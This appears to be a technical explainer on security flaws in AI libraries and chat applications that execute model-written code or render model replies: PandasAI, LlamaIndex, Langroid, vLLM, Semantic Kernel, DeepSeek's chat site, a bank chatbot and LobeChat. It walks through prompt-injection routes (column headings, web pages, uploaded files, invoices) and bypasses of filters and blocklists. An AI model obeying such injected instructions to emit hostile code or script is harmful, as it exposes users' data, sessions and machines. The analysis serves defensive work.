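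Generating code lets Python do the arithmetic, as in LangChain's calculator, so the sums are exact. The program may still be wrong, for instance if it sorts by the wrong column, but anyone who knows Python can check it. The same two lines also work on ten rows or ten million. A model that answered directly would need every row in its prompt, and a large table would be expensive to send or would not fit.

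Generated code also keeps most of the table away from the company that runs the model. PandasAI 2 sent only a small sample of rows, after replacing sensitive values with random ones and shuffling the rest. The `enforce_privacy` setting reduced this to the column names, but it did not restrict the generated program, which ran where the whole table was.

### Reports and repairs from 2023 to 2025

The timeline in NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* starts on 29 April 2023, when an outside researcher publicly reported a problem in PandasAI. The next entry is 14 months later, but several CVEs fall in between. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) describes code execution through a crafted question in versions up to 0.8.0. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023), from the same month, describes code execution through the function `_is_jailbreak`, which was presumably part of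 the library's defences.

SinaptikAI tried to restrict what generated code could do, but a similar flaw then turned up in a feature that produces synthetic data. According to *CVE-2024-23752*, an entry by the security company Averlon, an attacker could create a table that described a program in English, and PandasAI versions up to 1.5.17 would generate and run the program.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported further problems on 27 June 2024, and the maintainers released their first fixes on 16 July. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pandas-ai* lists two changes that probably date from this period. Version 2.2.9 added a "security agent", and version 2.2.10 blocklisted four names, including Python's module for operating-system functions. Version 2.4.0 later limited generated code to certain functions of the permitted libraries.

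On 22 October NVIDIA contacted CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure. PandasAI confirmed on 20 November that its fixes blocked NVIDIA's original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent an updated demonstration that got around the fixes by other routes.

CERT/CC issued CVE-2024-12366 on 11 February 2025, more than 21 months after the first public report. Averlon's *CVE-2024-12366* scores it 9.8. CERT/CC concluded that the controls in version 2.4.3 and earlier could not distinguish legitimate from malicious input, so the tighter limits of version 2.4.0 had not been enough either.

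### Why filtering generated Python failed

NVIDIA found the flaw during a routine check of an internal data-analysis tool that used PandasAI. Before a request reached the library, the tool's own defences checked whether the topic was permitted and extracted the data and type of plot the user wanted. PandasAI then filtered the generated code before running it, but the team wrote requests that got through every step.

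It also tested the filter without a real model. The published demonstration instead uses a few lines of code that return the same hostile program for every question. This is a useful way to test such a library because the result does not depend on how easily someone can trick a particular model.

The filter's main problem was that programs could reach unlisted libraries through the permitted ones. Pandas, for example, imports many other modules for its own work, and Python does little to stop a program from using those modules through pandas. A program that imports only pandas can therefore pass a check of library names and still run other code. NVIDIA got past the filter by calling functions from unlisted libraries that the permitted ones had imported. A filter of this kind also inspects the program's text before it runs, so it can miss calls to functions that are selected only during the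 run.

LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to documents and other data, had a similar feature whose filter failed for a simpler reason. Its PandasQueryEngine answers questions about a table by passing generated code to functions named `safe_exec` and `safe_eval`, which permit nine libraries. *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, notes that six of the nine are outside Python's standard library and contain functions an attacker could misuse directly. For example, pandas can read and write files and load saved objects in a format that may run code when opened, so an attacker doesn't need a route out of pandas. HiddenLayer scored the flaw at 7.8.

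In HiddenLayer's scenario, the attacker publishes a table on a website and hides an instruction to the model in a column heading. A privacy setting that sent only column names to the model would still have sent the instruction.

LlamaIndex had already repaired this filter more than once. One version searched the generated code for underscores, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-396* (2026) describes a way around that check, with a severity score of 9.8. *CVE-2024-3098 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes another bypass, of an earlier fix.

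An allowlist works well in design A because each permitted item allows very little. For example, "bar" can only mean a bar chart. In these filters, a single permitted item can be an entire library, with all its functions and everything it imports. A developer can shorten the list, but data analysis often requires the same functions that make the libraries risky, such as those that read files.

Stricter filters also block honest users. PandasAI 2.2.15 fixed a keyword check that flagged harmless phrases such as "through osmosis", presumably because "osmosis" starts with "os", the name of Python's operating-system module. NumExpr's filter similarly rejected numbers in scientific notation.

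### A model that checks the code, and a container

SinaptikAI responded to NVIDIA's findings with a security setting that can be standard, advanced or none. It also offered a sandbox and a check by a language model.

PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent* describes the model-based check as a beta feature that may require a licence. According to the page, the check identifies whether a query could generate malicious code, whereas NVIDIA describes it as checking the code itself. A check on the user's question alone would miss an instruction in a column heading. In both cases, an attacker can also try to mislead the checking model, because it processes text that the attacker has influenced. NVIDIA accepts the check as an extra layer of protection but considers it possible to bypass.

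The sandbox runs the generated program in a Docker container with its own file system, no network connection and limits on resource use. A hostile program can still run there, but it has access to much less. This protection doesn't depend on detecting dangerous programs, whereas with a filter or a checking model, a single missed program can let an attacker take over the server.

NVIDIA calls such isolation "the only reliable boundary". It rates the risk as high without a sandbox, medium with Docker, and low if the program runs on a separate machine. Docker gets a medium rating because the program is still on the same machine as the application. Companies that host AI assistants run generated code in sandboxes on their own machines. NVIDIA also recommends isolating each run, so that a hostile program can affect only one session or user.

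Even a good container leaves some risk. The program needs the table to answer the question, so a hostile program can read it too, and can return a false answer. Without a network connection, it can't send the data straight to an outsider, but it can still put confidential rows into the answer for a user who is not allowed to see them.

### Weaker defaults in PandasAI 3

Version 3.0.0 came out on 7 October 2025 and was still the latest release in June 2026. Its documentation is much more open about code execution. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* begins by saying that the library executes Python written by language models. It strongly recommends the sandbox for public applications, untrusted input, sensitive data and production use in general.

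But the sandbox is off by default. To use it, a developer has to install a separate package, have Docker running, start the sandbox and pass it to the `chat` function. Someone who skips these steps still gets an answer, and nothing in it indicates that the program ran without isolation.

In *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, a report submitted to the vulnerability database VulDB in March 2026, Eric-b (2026) found that PandasAI's developers had also removed the old code filter while moving towards Docker, but had never made Docker the default. Unless the application supplies a sandbox, the library runs generated code through a plain call to `exec`, with all of Python's built-in functions available. A default installation of version 3.0.0 therefore has less protection than version 2.4.3, whose safeguards CERT/CC had already found inadequate.

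This flaw became CVE-2026-4998 on 28 March 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) notes that SinaptikAI did not respond to the report, and lists scores of 7.3 and 6.9 under two versions of CVSS. Both are lower than the 9.8 for the filtered version, mainly because VulDB rated the possible damage to the system as low. That rating is hard to justify for a flaw that lets someone run any Python with the application's permissions.

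Developers who rely on vulnerability databases could easily make PandasAI less safe by upgrading it. Safety's *pandasai* gives 3.0.0 as the "latest secure version" and lists CVE-2024-12366 as affecting only versions before 2.4.2. GitLab's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), by contrast, still listed no solution in May 2026. A team that followed Safety's page would move from a version with an incomplete filter for generated Python to one with no filter, and would reasonably believe it had fixed the problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-30273* (2026) also records a separate SQL injection flaw in version 3.0.0.

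NVIDIA recommends keeping filters as a second layer, but it also warns that relying on them alone creates a false sense of security, which is an argument for removing the filter. Requiring Docker would make the library unusable for many people who run it in a notebook. SinaptikAI could instead have made the choice explicit by preventing `chat` from running until the developer either passes a sandbox or sets an option that permits unisolated code.

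### Evaporate: writing a function instead of reading every document

The most obvious attacker in PandasAI is the person asking the question, whereas in LlamaIndex's Evaporate feature it is the author of a document. Evaporate extracts fields, such as a name or a date, from a collection of documents and returns them as a table, so a user would have little reason to expect it to run new code.

The idea comes from a research prototype of the same name, described in *Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views of Heterogeneous Data* (Arora, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The paper gives the example of US regulatory reviews of medical devices, which are PDFs of about 20 pages. Medical researchers want particular details from each review, such as the device's classification.

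Having a model read every document is the obvious method, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of documents. In March 2023, the researchers estimated that reading 55 million Wikipedia articles once would cost more than $110,000 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and ten times that with a more expensive model. Organisations would also have to repeat the work whenever the documents changed.

Evaporate takes advantage of the fact that similar documents tend to present the same detail in the same way. The model reads a small sample and writes a function for each field. For the name of the earlier device to which a review compares a new one, the function might be:

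```python
def get_device_name_field(text):
    for line in text.splitlines():
        if line.startswith("Predicate device name:"):
            return line.split(":", 1)[1].strip()
```

This code looks for a line with the right label and returns whatever follows the colon. Python can run it on a million documents without calling the model again.

Writing functions can take less processing than having the model read every document, depending on the number of documents, *n*, and the number of fields, *m*. If writing one function takes as much processing as reading *k* documents, then writing one for each field takes as much as reading *k* × *m* documents, compared with *n* for reading them all. The two methods take equal processing at about 40 documents for 10 fields and at about 2,500 fields for 10,000 documents, which both imply that *k* is about 4. Using functions to extract 10 fields from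 10,000 documents would therefore take about as much processing as reading 40 documents, a 250-fold saving.

But a single function per field was less accurate than direct reading, scoring 13.8 points lower on average on F1. This measure, out of 100, combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system finds. The researchers' improved version has the model write many functions for each field. It compares their results with the model's own reading of up to ten sample documents, discards the weak functions and combines the results of the rest. This version beat direct reading by 10.1 points, and the model processed 110 times fewer documents.

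These results show why a developer would want the feature, but the more accurate version also runs more generated programs, which probably nobody reads. One of the paper's two prompts encouraged the model to import any Python library, so a filter on imports would have interfered with the method.

LlamaIndex's version runs the functions with `exec`. HiddenLayer's *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* (30 August 2024) describes the process. The developer lists the fields and calls `fit_fields`. For each field, LlamaIndex sends the model some text from the documents and asks for an extraction function. It extracts the code from the reply and, without checking it, gives it to `run_fn_on_nodes`, which passes it to `exec` for each piece of text. LlamaIndex limits each run to one second, which helps against endless loops but does little to stop an attack, since a program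 can read a password file in far less time.

If one of the documents is a web page with a hidden instruction, the model may return the attacker's function instead of the one LlamaIndex requested. Running the feature on a personal laptop offers no protection, because the attack comes from the web page rather than the laptop's owner. HiddenLayer gave the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and listed versions 0.7.9 and later as affected. The score would have been 9.8 if the attack had not required someone to start the extraction.

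The developers knew about the danger. In a comment in `run_fn_on_nodes`, they note that the function calls `exec` and add, "There are definitely security holes with this approach, use with caution." But the comment is several calls below `fit_fields`, in a function that someone using the feature never needs to open.

HiddenLayer contacted LlamaIndex on 6 June 2024 about the filter in PandasQueryEngine. LlamaIndex replied the same day that its security policy excluded code in its experimental package from CVEs and also exempted Evaporate because "it is clearly known that it uses exec". The use of exec was clear to the maintainers and to anyone who had read the policy or the source code, but the exemption made it harder for everyone else to discover, because a scanner that looks for CVEs can't report one that was never issued.

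People have continued to report the problem. huntr's *run-llama / llama_index*, a list of submissions to the bug-reporting platform, includes a January 2026 report about code execution in Evaporate, which huntr closed as a duplicate. It also includes a June 2025 report about a LlamaIndex component that connects to PandasAI, closed as "not applicable". A developer who used that component could have added PandasAI's code execution to an application without choosing PandasAI directly.

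A safer version of Evaporate could ask the model for a text pattern, such as a label and the characters expected after it, and have fixed code apply the pattern. A badly written pattern can be slow or match the wrong text, but it cannot open a file. This would probably work for many fields but not all. When Arora and colleagues steered the model towards pattern-based functions, it wrote the better function for 31% to 91% of fields, depending on the collection.

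### Langroid's table expressions

Langroid, another Python framework for building applications on language models, had a similar but narrower flaw. Its LanceDocChatAgent answers questions about documents by having the model fill in a query plan, a form with named fields. NVD's *CVE-2025-46725 Detail* identifies the field `dataframe_calc`, which holds a calculation to perform on a table. Langroid passed its contents to the `eval` function in pandas. The query plan resembles the short chart description in design A, except that one of its fields contained an expression to execute.

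INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), dated 20 May, lists scores of 9.8 and 8.1 under two versions of CVSS. Langroid 0.53.15 added warnings to the documentation and a default-on filter against the most common attacks. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), from the same day, covers the same use of `eval` in TableChatAgent, Langroid's feature for answering questions about tables.

Less than nine months after Langroid introduced a filter in TableChatAgent, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2 February 2026) described how an attacker could bypass it by combining permitted table operations. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25481* gives the bypass a severity score of 9.6 and lists it as fixed in version 0.59.32. A blocklist in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel also failed.

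## vLLM and Semantic Kernel: argument values evaluated as Python

Langroid's developers had the model write a calculation, so anyone who read the query plan could guess that something would later evaluate it. In vLLM and Semantic Kernel, the model only supplied a value for a function argument, such as a number or a city name, and the library then evaluated it as Python.

### How vLLM converts a model's text

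vLLM, the open-source program for running language models on servers, began in a laboratory at UC Berkeley and has had over 2,000 contributors. A company that wants to run a downloadable model on its own hardware can install vLLM and send it requests over a network, much as it would send them to OpenAI.

Suppose a restaurant's application offers the model a function that books a table and takes an integer number of guests. When the model calls this function, vLLM finds the call in the model's reply and passes it in structured form to the application, which makes the booking.

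The number of guests arrives as text, so the application must convert the character "3" to the number 3 before comparing it with the number of free seats. Programmers call this step type conversion, and the code for it is usually simple. If the description lists the type as "integer", the converter tries to read an integer and reports an error if it finds "three or four". If the type is "string", the converter leaves the text as it is.

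Models write their tool calls in different formats, so vLLM has multiple parsers. The parser for Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba coding model, handles a format resembling XML, in which each value is plain text between two tags. The format doesn't distinguish the number 3 from the text "3", so the parser relies on the type in the application's description. It converted standard types normally. According to the security company Miggo, it tried to read values of any other type as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and called `eval` on them if that failed.

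The fallback to `eval` probably looked helpful. A model that has seen a lot of Python may well write `{'guests': 3, 'outside': True}`, which is valid Python but not valid JSON, because JSON requires double quotation marks and a lower-case `true`. `eval` can read this, but it also runs any other Python expression the model writes.

### When the fallback ran, and for how long

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives three conditions for reaching the call to `eval`. The server must have automatic tool calling switched on, its operator must have selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the tool's description must leave a parameter's type undefined or give one that the parser doesn't recognise.

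The operator sets the first two when starting the server, and they are the normal settings for using tools with Qwen3-Coder. The third depends on the application that sends the request, so an operator can't rule it out by checking the server's settings. It is also easy to leave out a type by mistake.

None of the three looks like permission to run code. An operator who turns on tool calling would expect the application to run the functions on its own machine. But the call to `eval` ran on the vLLM server, before the application had received anything. The cloud security company Wiz points out in *CVE-2025-9141* that this server may hold the model's weights and the keys to other services.

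The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* explains that the flaw is not rated "critical" because the attacker needs a valid login, and adds that it never affected Red Hat's own products. Without the login requirement, the score would be 9.8 if the other ratings stayed the same. The requirement gives less protection than it seems to, though, because an application that summarises web pages uses its own login to send the model text written by strangers.

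Only two releases had the flaw, 0.10.0 and 0.10.1. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) lists every version from 0.10.0 to before 0.10.1.1 as affected. According to Wiz, the developers merged the parser in July 2025 and released the repaired version on 20 August, the day the flaw became public. The code was therefore in the project for roughly three to seven weeks. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141 vllm* (2025) shows that Red Hat logged the problem on 19 August, with a deadline of the next day.

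Wiz reports that Google's automated code reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, flagged this use of `eval` as a critical vulnerability while the parser was still a proposal, and that the developers merged the parser without dealing with the comment. Wiz's page carries a notice that AI generated it, so the account deserves some caution, although the page does cite the review discussion on GitHub. If the account is right, the flaw was detected before the merge, and acting on the warning could have kept it out of the project.

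### Accepting only literal values

`ast.literal_eval`, Python's safer alternative to `eval`, accepts very little besides literals, which are values written out in full, such as `3`, `'Paris'` or `[1, 2]`. It parses the text into a syntax tree, which represents the expression's grammatical structure, and builds the value from that tree without running the text as code. It can build text, numbers, true and false, the empty value `None`, and collections of these, such as lists and dictionaries. It raises an error if the text contains a variable name or a function call.

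| Text from the model | `eval` | Literal-only parser |
|---|---|---|
| `3` | the number 3 | the number 3 |
| `{'guests': 3, 'outside': True}` | a dictionary with two entries | the same dictionary |
| `len('Paris')` | 5, after calling the function `len` | an error |
| `60 * 60` | 3600 | an error |
| `Paris` | an error, unless a variable has that name | an error |

After an error, the parser can reject the tool call or return the original text. Returning the text seems better when the parameter's type is unknown. For `Paris`, the text is the value the application needs. An expression such as `len('Paris')` reaches the application as a string, which does no harm unless the application evaluates it.

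vLLM's users would have lost almost nothing. vLLM hands a tool call to the application as JSON, which can hold text, numbers, true, false, null, lists and dictionaries, and a literal-only parser can produce all of those. The one real loss is the occasional sum. A model that writes `60 * 60` for the number of seconds in an hour gets its answer computed by `eval` and refused by the safer function. An application that cares about this can declare the parameter as an integer, and the model will probably do the multiplication itself.

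The Python documentation warns that literal parsing can still exhaust memory or crash the process on a fairly small input, so a public server should also limit the length of a value. A crash is a far smaller problem, though, than an outsider running programs on the machine. Wiz describes the actual fix only as removing the unsafe call to `eval`.

### A search for hotels in Paris

In Semantic Kernel, the argument value evaluated as Python was the city in Microsoft's hotel finder. If a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model calls the function `search_hotels` with the city set to "Paris".

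The hotels are in an in-memory vector store, which keeps its records in the program's own memory and needs no external database. Each record has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that a search for "quiet, near the river" can find descriptions with similar meanings but different words. Before it compares any embeddings, the search function applies a filter that drops every hotel outside Paris. Semantic Kernel wrote that filter as a line of Python:

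```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

Here, `lambda` creates an unnamed function that takes a record, `x`, and checks whether its city equals the text on the right. Semantic Kernel assembled the line as text, putting the model's value between the quotation marks, and `eval` turned that text into a working function.

Now suppose the user wants a hotel in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. The same template produces this:

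```python
lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'
```

Python treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so it reads the city as "L" and tries to interpret the remaining letters as code. They aren't valid code, so the search fails with an error. This failure is accidental. An attacker exploiting the same flaw would need to supply text that Python accepts as code.

A tester who tried only Paris, Rome and Berlin would never see this. Names with apostrophes are a quick test for this class of flaw, and a bug report that a search "doesn't work for L'Aquila" deserves attention from someone who knows security.

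The design was fairly new. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025) announced in June that version 1.34 had replaced the library's older filter objects with lambda expressions. Under the old interface, a developer who wanted records in the category "AI" passed the field name and the value as separate arguments to a function named `equal_to`. The announcement presented lambdas as clearer and safer because a developer's editor can check them for mistakes, but the editor can't check a lambda that the library assembles later from a model's reply.

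### Three checks and an incomplete blocklist

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated that someone might try to run code through a filter, and they put three defences in front of it.

The library first parsed the filter into a syntax tree and accepted it only if the whole thing was a single lambda expression, which ruled out statements such as imports and class definitions. It then rejected any filter that contained a name on a blocklist, which included `eval`, `exec` and `open`. Finally, it evaluated the filter in an environment without Python's built-in functions, to limit what a filter could do if it got past the blocklist.

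Many developers would have approved this in a review, but the blocklist was incomplete. Microsoft's researchers got a filter through all three defences and started a program on the machine running the agent.

The syntax check could not stop this on its own, because it established that the filter was a lambda, and a lambda can contain any expression. Protection therefore depended mostly on the blocklist. Microsoft considers blocklists inherently fragile in a language as flexible as Python, where there is often another way to write a forbidden operation.

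### Listing the permitted syntax

Microsoft describes the repair as four layers of protection, and says version 1.39.4 is safe to use. The layers are easiest to follow with the tree for the Paris filter, which looks roughly like this inside the lambda:

```
comparison (==)
    left:   the field "city" of the name "x"
    right:  the literal "Paris"
```

One layer is an allowlist of the kinds of syntax that may appear in the tree, such as comparisons, logical operators, arithmetic and literals. Another is an allowlist of functions the filter may call. A third restricts bare names to the lambda's own parameter, here `x`, so the filter can't refer to a module or any other object by name. The last is a blocklist of attributes that lead from an ordinary value into Python's internals.

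An allowlist of syntax is stronger than a blocklist mainly because it rejects constructs that its author forgot or that later versions of Python introduce, while a blocklist lets them through. Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to discover, because they break legitimate filters and developers complain. A gap in a blocklist doesn't break any legitimate filter, so an attacker may be the first to notice it.

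Filters suit this approach because they use only a small part of Python. About a dozen kinds of syntax cover most comparisons people need, whereas the lists in PandasAI's filters had to allow entire libraries.

The blocklist of attributes is the weakest of the four layers. The library can't forbid all attributes, because it has to allow legitimate ones like `x.city`. But developers declare the fields of their records when they set up a store, so Semantic Kernel could allow only those fields. A hotel finder would then accept `x.city` and `x.price`, and nobody would have to keep a list of Python's internals up to date.

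A library can go further and not pass the approved text to `eval` at all. IPython, an interactive shell for Python, has an evaluator with several policies. Its "forbidden" policy evaluates nothing, and its "dangerous" policy uses ordinary `eval`. The policies in between evaluate the parsed tree piece by piece, as `ast.literal_eval` does, but support more kinds of syntax. An evaluator built this way can't run a construct that its author never considered, because it has no general interpreter behind it.

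All four layers inspect the finished line, and none of them deals with the quotation marks. A copy of the source code from Microsoft (2025), mirrored in April 2026, shows a separate change that does. The library still writes the filter as a line of Python, but it now passes the value through `repr`, a built-in function that writes a value as a correct Python literal. For L'Aquila, `repr` chooses double quotation marks:

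```python
lambda x: x.city == "L'Aquila"
```

If a name contains both kinds of quotation mark, `repr` adds the necessary escape characters. The search for L'Aquila therefore works, and city names can no longer be parsed as code, which makes this the more fundamental fix for the hotel finder. The four layers still matter for applications that let people write whole filters.

The repair seems to have arrived in stages. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) describes the patch in 1.39.4 only as blocking dangerous attribute names, and Miggo, which examined the patch, found the same. According to the notes for version 1.39.2, collected by the release-tracking site NewReleases, the developers "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores. That may have been the switch from a blocklist to an allowlist. If so, most of the four layers were already in place when 1.39.4 completed them. A list of changes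 mirrored by Morph also includes a "refinement" of the same filter on 12 March 2026, the day before version 1.41.0. Upgrading to a current release is therefore better than stopping at 1.39.4.

### What the advisories told users

The fix came out on 10 February 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, and the CVE Program published its record nine days later. The record's score of 10 appears to be a small mistake. It lists the attack as requiring some privileges, for which the CVSS formula gives 9.9, the score in both GitLab's and Microsoft's advisories.

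A more serious problem is that the early advisories didn't mention language models. In a security record dated 10 March, Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker sending a crafted filter string to an application that "allows users to submit filter strings", and rates exploitation as unlikely. The record is inconsistent about whether the attacker has to sign in. A team whose hotel finder had only a chat box and no filter field could reasonably have concluded from this that the flaw didn't concern them.

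Microsoft corrected that impression in a longer account published on 7 May 2026, nearly three months after the fix. It showed that a single prompt was enough, because the model filled in the city and the library wrote the filter. Microsoft blames the framework, since the model was built to turn requests into function calls. Like NVIDIA and OWASP, it advises developers to treat whatever the model supplies as untrusted. Following that advice would also have caught the vLLM flaw.

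The advisories also put these two very similar flaws in different categories. GitLab lists the vLLM flaw as deserialization of untrusted data, or turning transmitted text back into values without adequate checks. It lists the Semantic Kernel flaw as code injection, while Microsoft classifies it as an exposed dangerous function. Each label is defensible, but someone who searched a database for code injection would find only one of the two flaws.

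Neither flaw has led to a known attack. Wiz notes that demonstration code for the Semantic Kernel flaw is public and gives the flaw an EPSS estimate of about 0.09%, far below the 15% for Vanna's chart flaw.

The standard workaround was to avoid the in-memory store in production. In its documentation, Microsoft recommends the store for prototypes, but also for cases that need high-speed in-memory operations, which could easily include a finished product.

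Old versions are still widely downloaded. According to pepy.tech's *semantic-kernel*, which counts downloads of the Python package, the most downloaded version in the quarter to June 2026 was 1.36.0, which predates the fix. It made up 8.0% of downloads, against 4.8% for 1.39.4. The counts include repeated downloads by automated systems, and many programs that use the package presumably never use the in-memory store, so the figures don't measure how many applications are vulnerable. They do suggest that many projects have pinned an old version and not updated it.

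### Comparing two values without eval

The Paris filter checks whether one piece of text equals another. Python can do that directly:

```python
def in_chosen_city(hotel):
    return hotel.city == city
```

Here the variable `city` holds whatever the model supplied. Python compares its contents with the hotel's city without parsing them as code, so an apostrophe is just another character. A general-purpose library can't hard-code the field name "city", but Python can also look up a field by name. In the default filter, that name comes from the developer's description of the search function, and the model supplies only the value. This comparison doesn't need `eval`, a blocklist or an allowlist.

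Semantic Kernel could have used such a function without changing its interface, because its source code defines a filter as either a function or text. The default filter produced text.

Semantic Kernel probably took filters as text because it also works with external databases such as Pinecone and Qdrant, which can't run a Python function in the application's memory. Their connectors have to translate a filter into the database's own query language, so they need to see how the filter is written, and a line of text is convenient for that. Microsoft's shared search code imports Python's tools for parsing programs and for retrieving a function's source text, which suggests that the connectors do translate filters this way. The in-memory store has no query language to translate into, so its developers had it run the line as Python.

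Semantic Kernel could have passed the field, the operator and the value separately, as "city", "equals" and "Paris". A connector can translate those three items into any database's query language, and the in-memory store can do the comparison itself. The interface that Microsoft replaced in June 2025 worked roughly like this. Lambdas are easier for developers who write complicated conditions, such as a score between 0.5 and 0.9 combined with a particular tag, but Semantic Kernel could have offered them to developers and kept the three separate items for values that come from a model.

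## Formatted replies and spreadsheet formulas: output interpreted by another program

A chat application can run code that a model wrote even if its own code never calls `exec` or `eval`, because it passes the model's reply to a web browser, and browsers run scripts when they display a page. Spreadsheet programs similarly evaluate formulas. In both cases, the sink is in a program that the application's developers didn't write, and a formatting option can be enough to connect the model to it.

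### How a reply becomes a page

Language models usually format their replies in Markdown, a notation that marks bold text with asterisks. The application converts this into HTML, the language of web pages:

```
Markdown:   **March** was the best month.
HTML:       <strong>March</strong> was the best month.
```

A browser treats the parts of HTML in angle brackets, called tags, as instructions and displays the rest. The tag `<strong>` only makes a word bold, but other tags can carry JavaScript, the programming language built into browsers. The browser may run that code as soon as it displays the page, without a click. Many Markdown converters leave HTML tags unchanged, so a model can put a tag into the page by writing it in its reply.

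The two standard defences are encoding and sanitising. Encoding replaces the angle brackets with codes, so the browser displays a tag as text instead of acting on it. Sanitising keeps harmless tags such as `<strong>` and removes anything that could run script. An application that does neither is vulnerable to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs inside another user's page with that user's access. The script can then read what the page shows and send requests in the user's name.

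Images can contain scripts too. SVG, a common format for icons and charts, describes a drawing in tags much like those of HTML. A browser won't run the scripts in an SVG file that a page loads as an ordinary image, but it may run them if the application copies the SVG's text directly into the page. Mermaid, a tool that turns short descriptions into flowcharts, can display HTML in chart labels. A developer who adds diagrams to a chat window may not realise that this also allows HTML.

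### ChuanhuChatGPT's disabled sanitiser

ChuanhuChatGPT is an open-source web interface for chatting with language models. Its chat window is a component from Gradio, a library for building such interfaces, and the component sanitises messages by default. According to Gradio's documentation, switching this off "is not recommended, as it can lead to security vulnerabilities." ChuanhuChatGPT's developers had switched it off, probably because they built their own HTML for each message and the sanitiser would have interfered with it.

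The flaw became public in June 2024. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-3402* (2024), the developers had checked what users typed but not what the model replied. LangChain's developers had also treated the user as the only untrusted party in their calculator. The OSV record scores the flaw at 6.8 and classes it as stored XSS, meaning the application saves the script and can run it later in another user's browser.

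The developers fixed the flaw by turning sanitising back on in the chat window itself. Every message must pass through the window to appear on screen, so sanitising there covers them all. Most messages went through a conversion function, but those that already had their HTML wrapping left it early, and an automatic repair that Ma and colleagues tested missed them.

### Script in a chat website and a bank

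In late 2024, soon after DeepSeek released its R1-Lite model, security researcher Johann Rehberger found a similar flaw in the company's chat website. His browser ran HTML in a reply as script instead of displaying it as text, as he explains in *DeepSeek AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

Running script in one's own browser harms nobody else, so Rehberger looked for a way to make it run from another person's text. DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis. He put an instruction in a text file, and the model's reply contained working script. The script could read the login token stored in his browser, which he had already established was all an attacker needed to take over the session. His demonstration only displayed the token on his own screen. He couldn't find a dedicated channel for security reports, so he reported the flaw through the general contact form, and DeepSeek fixed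 it a day later.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes the same kind of flaw in a chatbot at the security firm's own bank. The chatbot could look up transactions and start actions such as adding a payee. When it repeated a payee's name, the browser treated tags in the name as HTML. The firm then got script into replies through a PDF invoice and the reference text of a bank transfer, both of which customers routinely receive from strangers. Transfer references can't contain angle brackets, which would normally rule out such an attack. But the model could add the brackets in its reply, so a check on the incoming text would have found no HTML to remove.

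The transfer demonstration was less complete than the invoice demonstration. Positive Security repeated some of the instructions in the chat because it was wary of sending many strange payments through a live banking system. The invoice attack was serious enough on its own, because its script could send requests to the bank as the customer, though in the demonstration it only fetched the customer's email address. The firm considered multi-factor authentication the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. The bank's website also had no content security policy, a set of rules that limit where the browser can load a page's scripts, images and other material from.

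The bank first classified the flaw as affecting only the user's own session, which would have been true if only the user could influence the reply. It corrected the classification after the firm explained the invoice and the transfer. The bank fixed the chatbot on 15 July 2026, two days after the report, and a quick retest suggested that the chatbot now encodes every reply.

A flaw that seems to affect only the user's own account can also start a longer attack. Quarkslab, another security company, described a test in June 2026 in which its team exploited a chain of web flaws, beginning with misplaced trust in a model, to get from an account with few rights to an administrator's.

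### LobeChat and the desktop

Browsers don't let a page's script start programs or read arbitrary files, so the DeepSeek flaw endangered the user's account but not the user's computer. Desktop applications built with Electron, a framework that packages a web page as a desktop program, deliberately relax this restriction. They have a part that displays the page and a main process with the same access as any other program on the computer. To do something a browser wouldn't allow, the page calls a function in the main process. Any script that gets into the page may be able to call the same function.

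LobeChat, an open-source chat application with a desktop version, had a flaw of this kind. A model's reply could contain a marked block, such as a drawing, which LobeChat displayed in a separate panel. OSV's *GHSA-m79r-r765-5f9j* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-59417, explains that LobeChat used the React interface library's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` feature to insert SVG drawings into the page without sanitising them.

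Zhengyu Liu and Jianjia Yu, who found the flaw, showed that a script in the drawing could call the main-process function for opening links, which passed any address to the operating system without checking it. Since an address can point to a program on the computer as well as to a website, the script could start programs. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.129.4 in September 2025.

Two more flaws followed. OSV's *GHSA-4gpc-rhpj-9443* (2026), published in January, describes the same problem with Mermaid diagrams, where HTML in a label could run script and then commands on the computer. MITRE's *CVE-2026-23733* (2026) lists 2.0.0-next.180 as the fixed version. Corgea's *LobeHub has a Cross-Site Scripting issue that escalates to Remote Code Execution* describes the second flaw, in which the code that chose how to display a block recognised four types of content and displayed everything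 else as HTML. vLLM's tool-call parser had likewise passed values of unknown type to `eval`. Both programs sent content that their developers had not planned for to the most powerful interpreter available, when an error message or plain text would have been safe.

In this last case, the script could call a main-process function that ran any command it received. An AI agent discovered the flaw, and people then confirmed it. Their demonstration required the user to connect LobeChat to a model server run by the attacker, which would be hard to get a victim to do. But an attacker who runs the server can send any reply and doesn't need to trick a model. The developers patched the flaw in version 2.1.48.

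All three LobeChat flaws could let an attacker run a program on the user's computer, yet their severity scores are 6.1, 9.6 and 6.2. The first score is low because its assessors rated the attack as local and the damage as slight, although the advisory describes full remote code execution. A team that installs updates in order of severity might have patched the Mermaid flaw immediately and left the other two for later.

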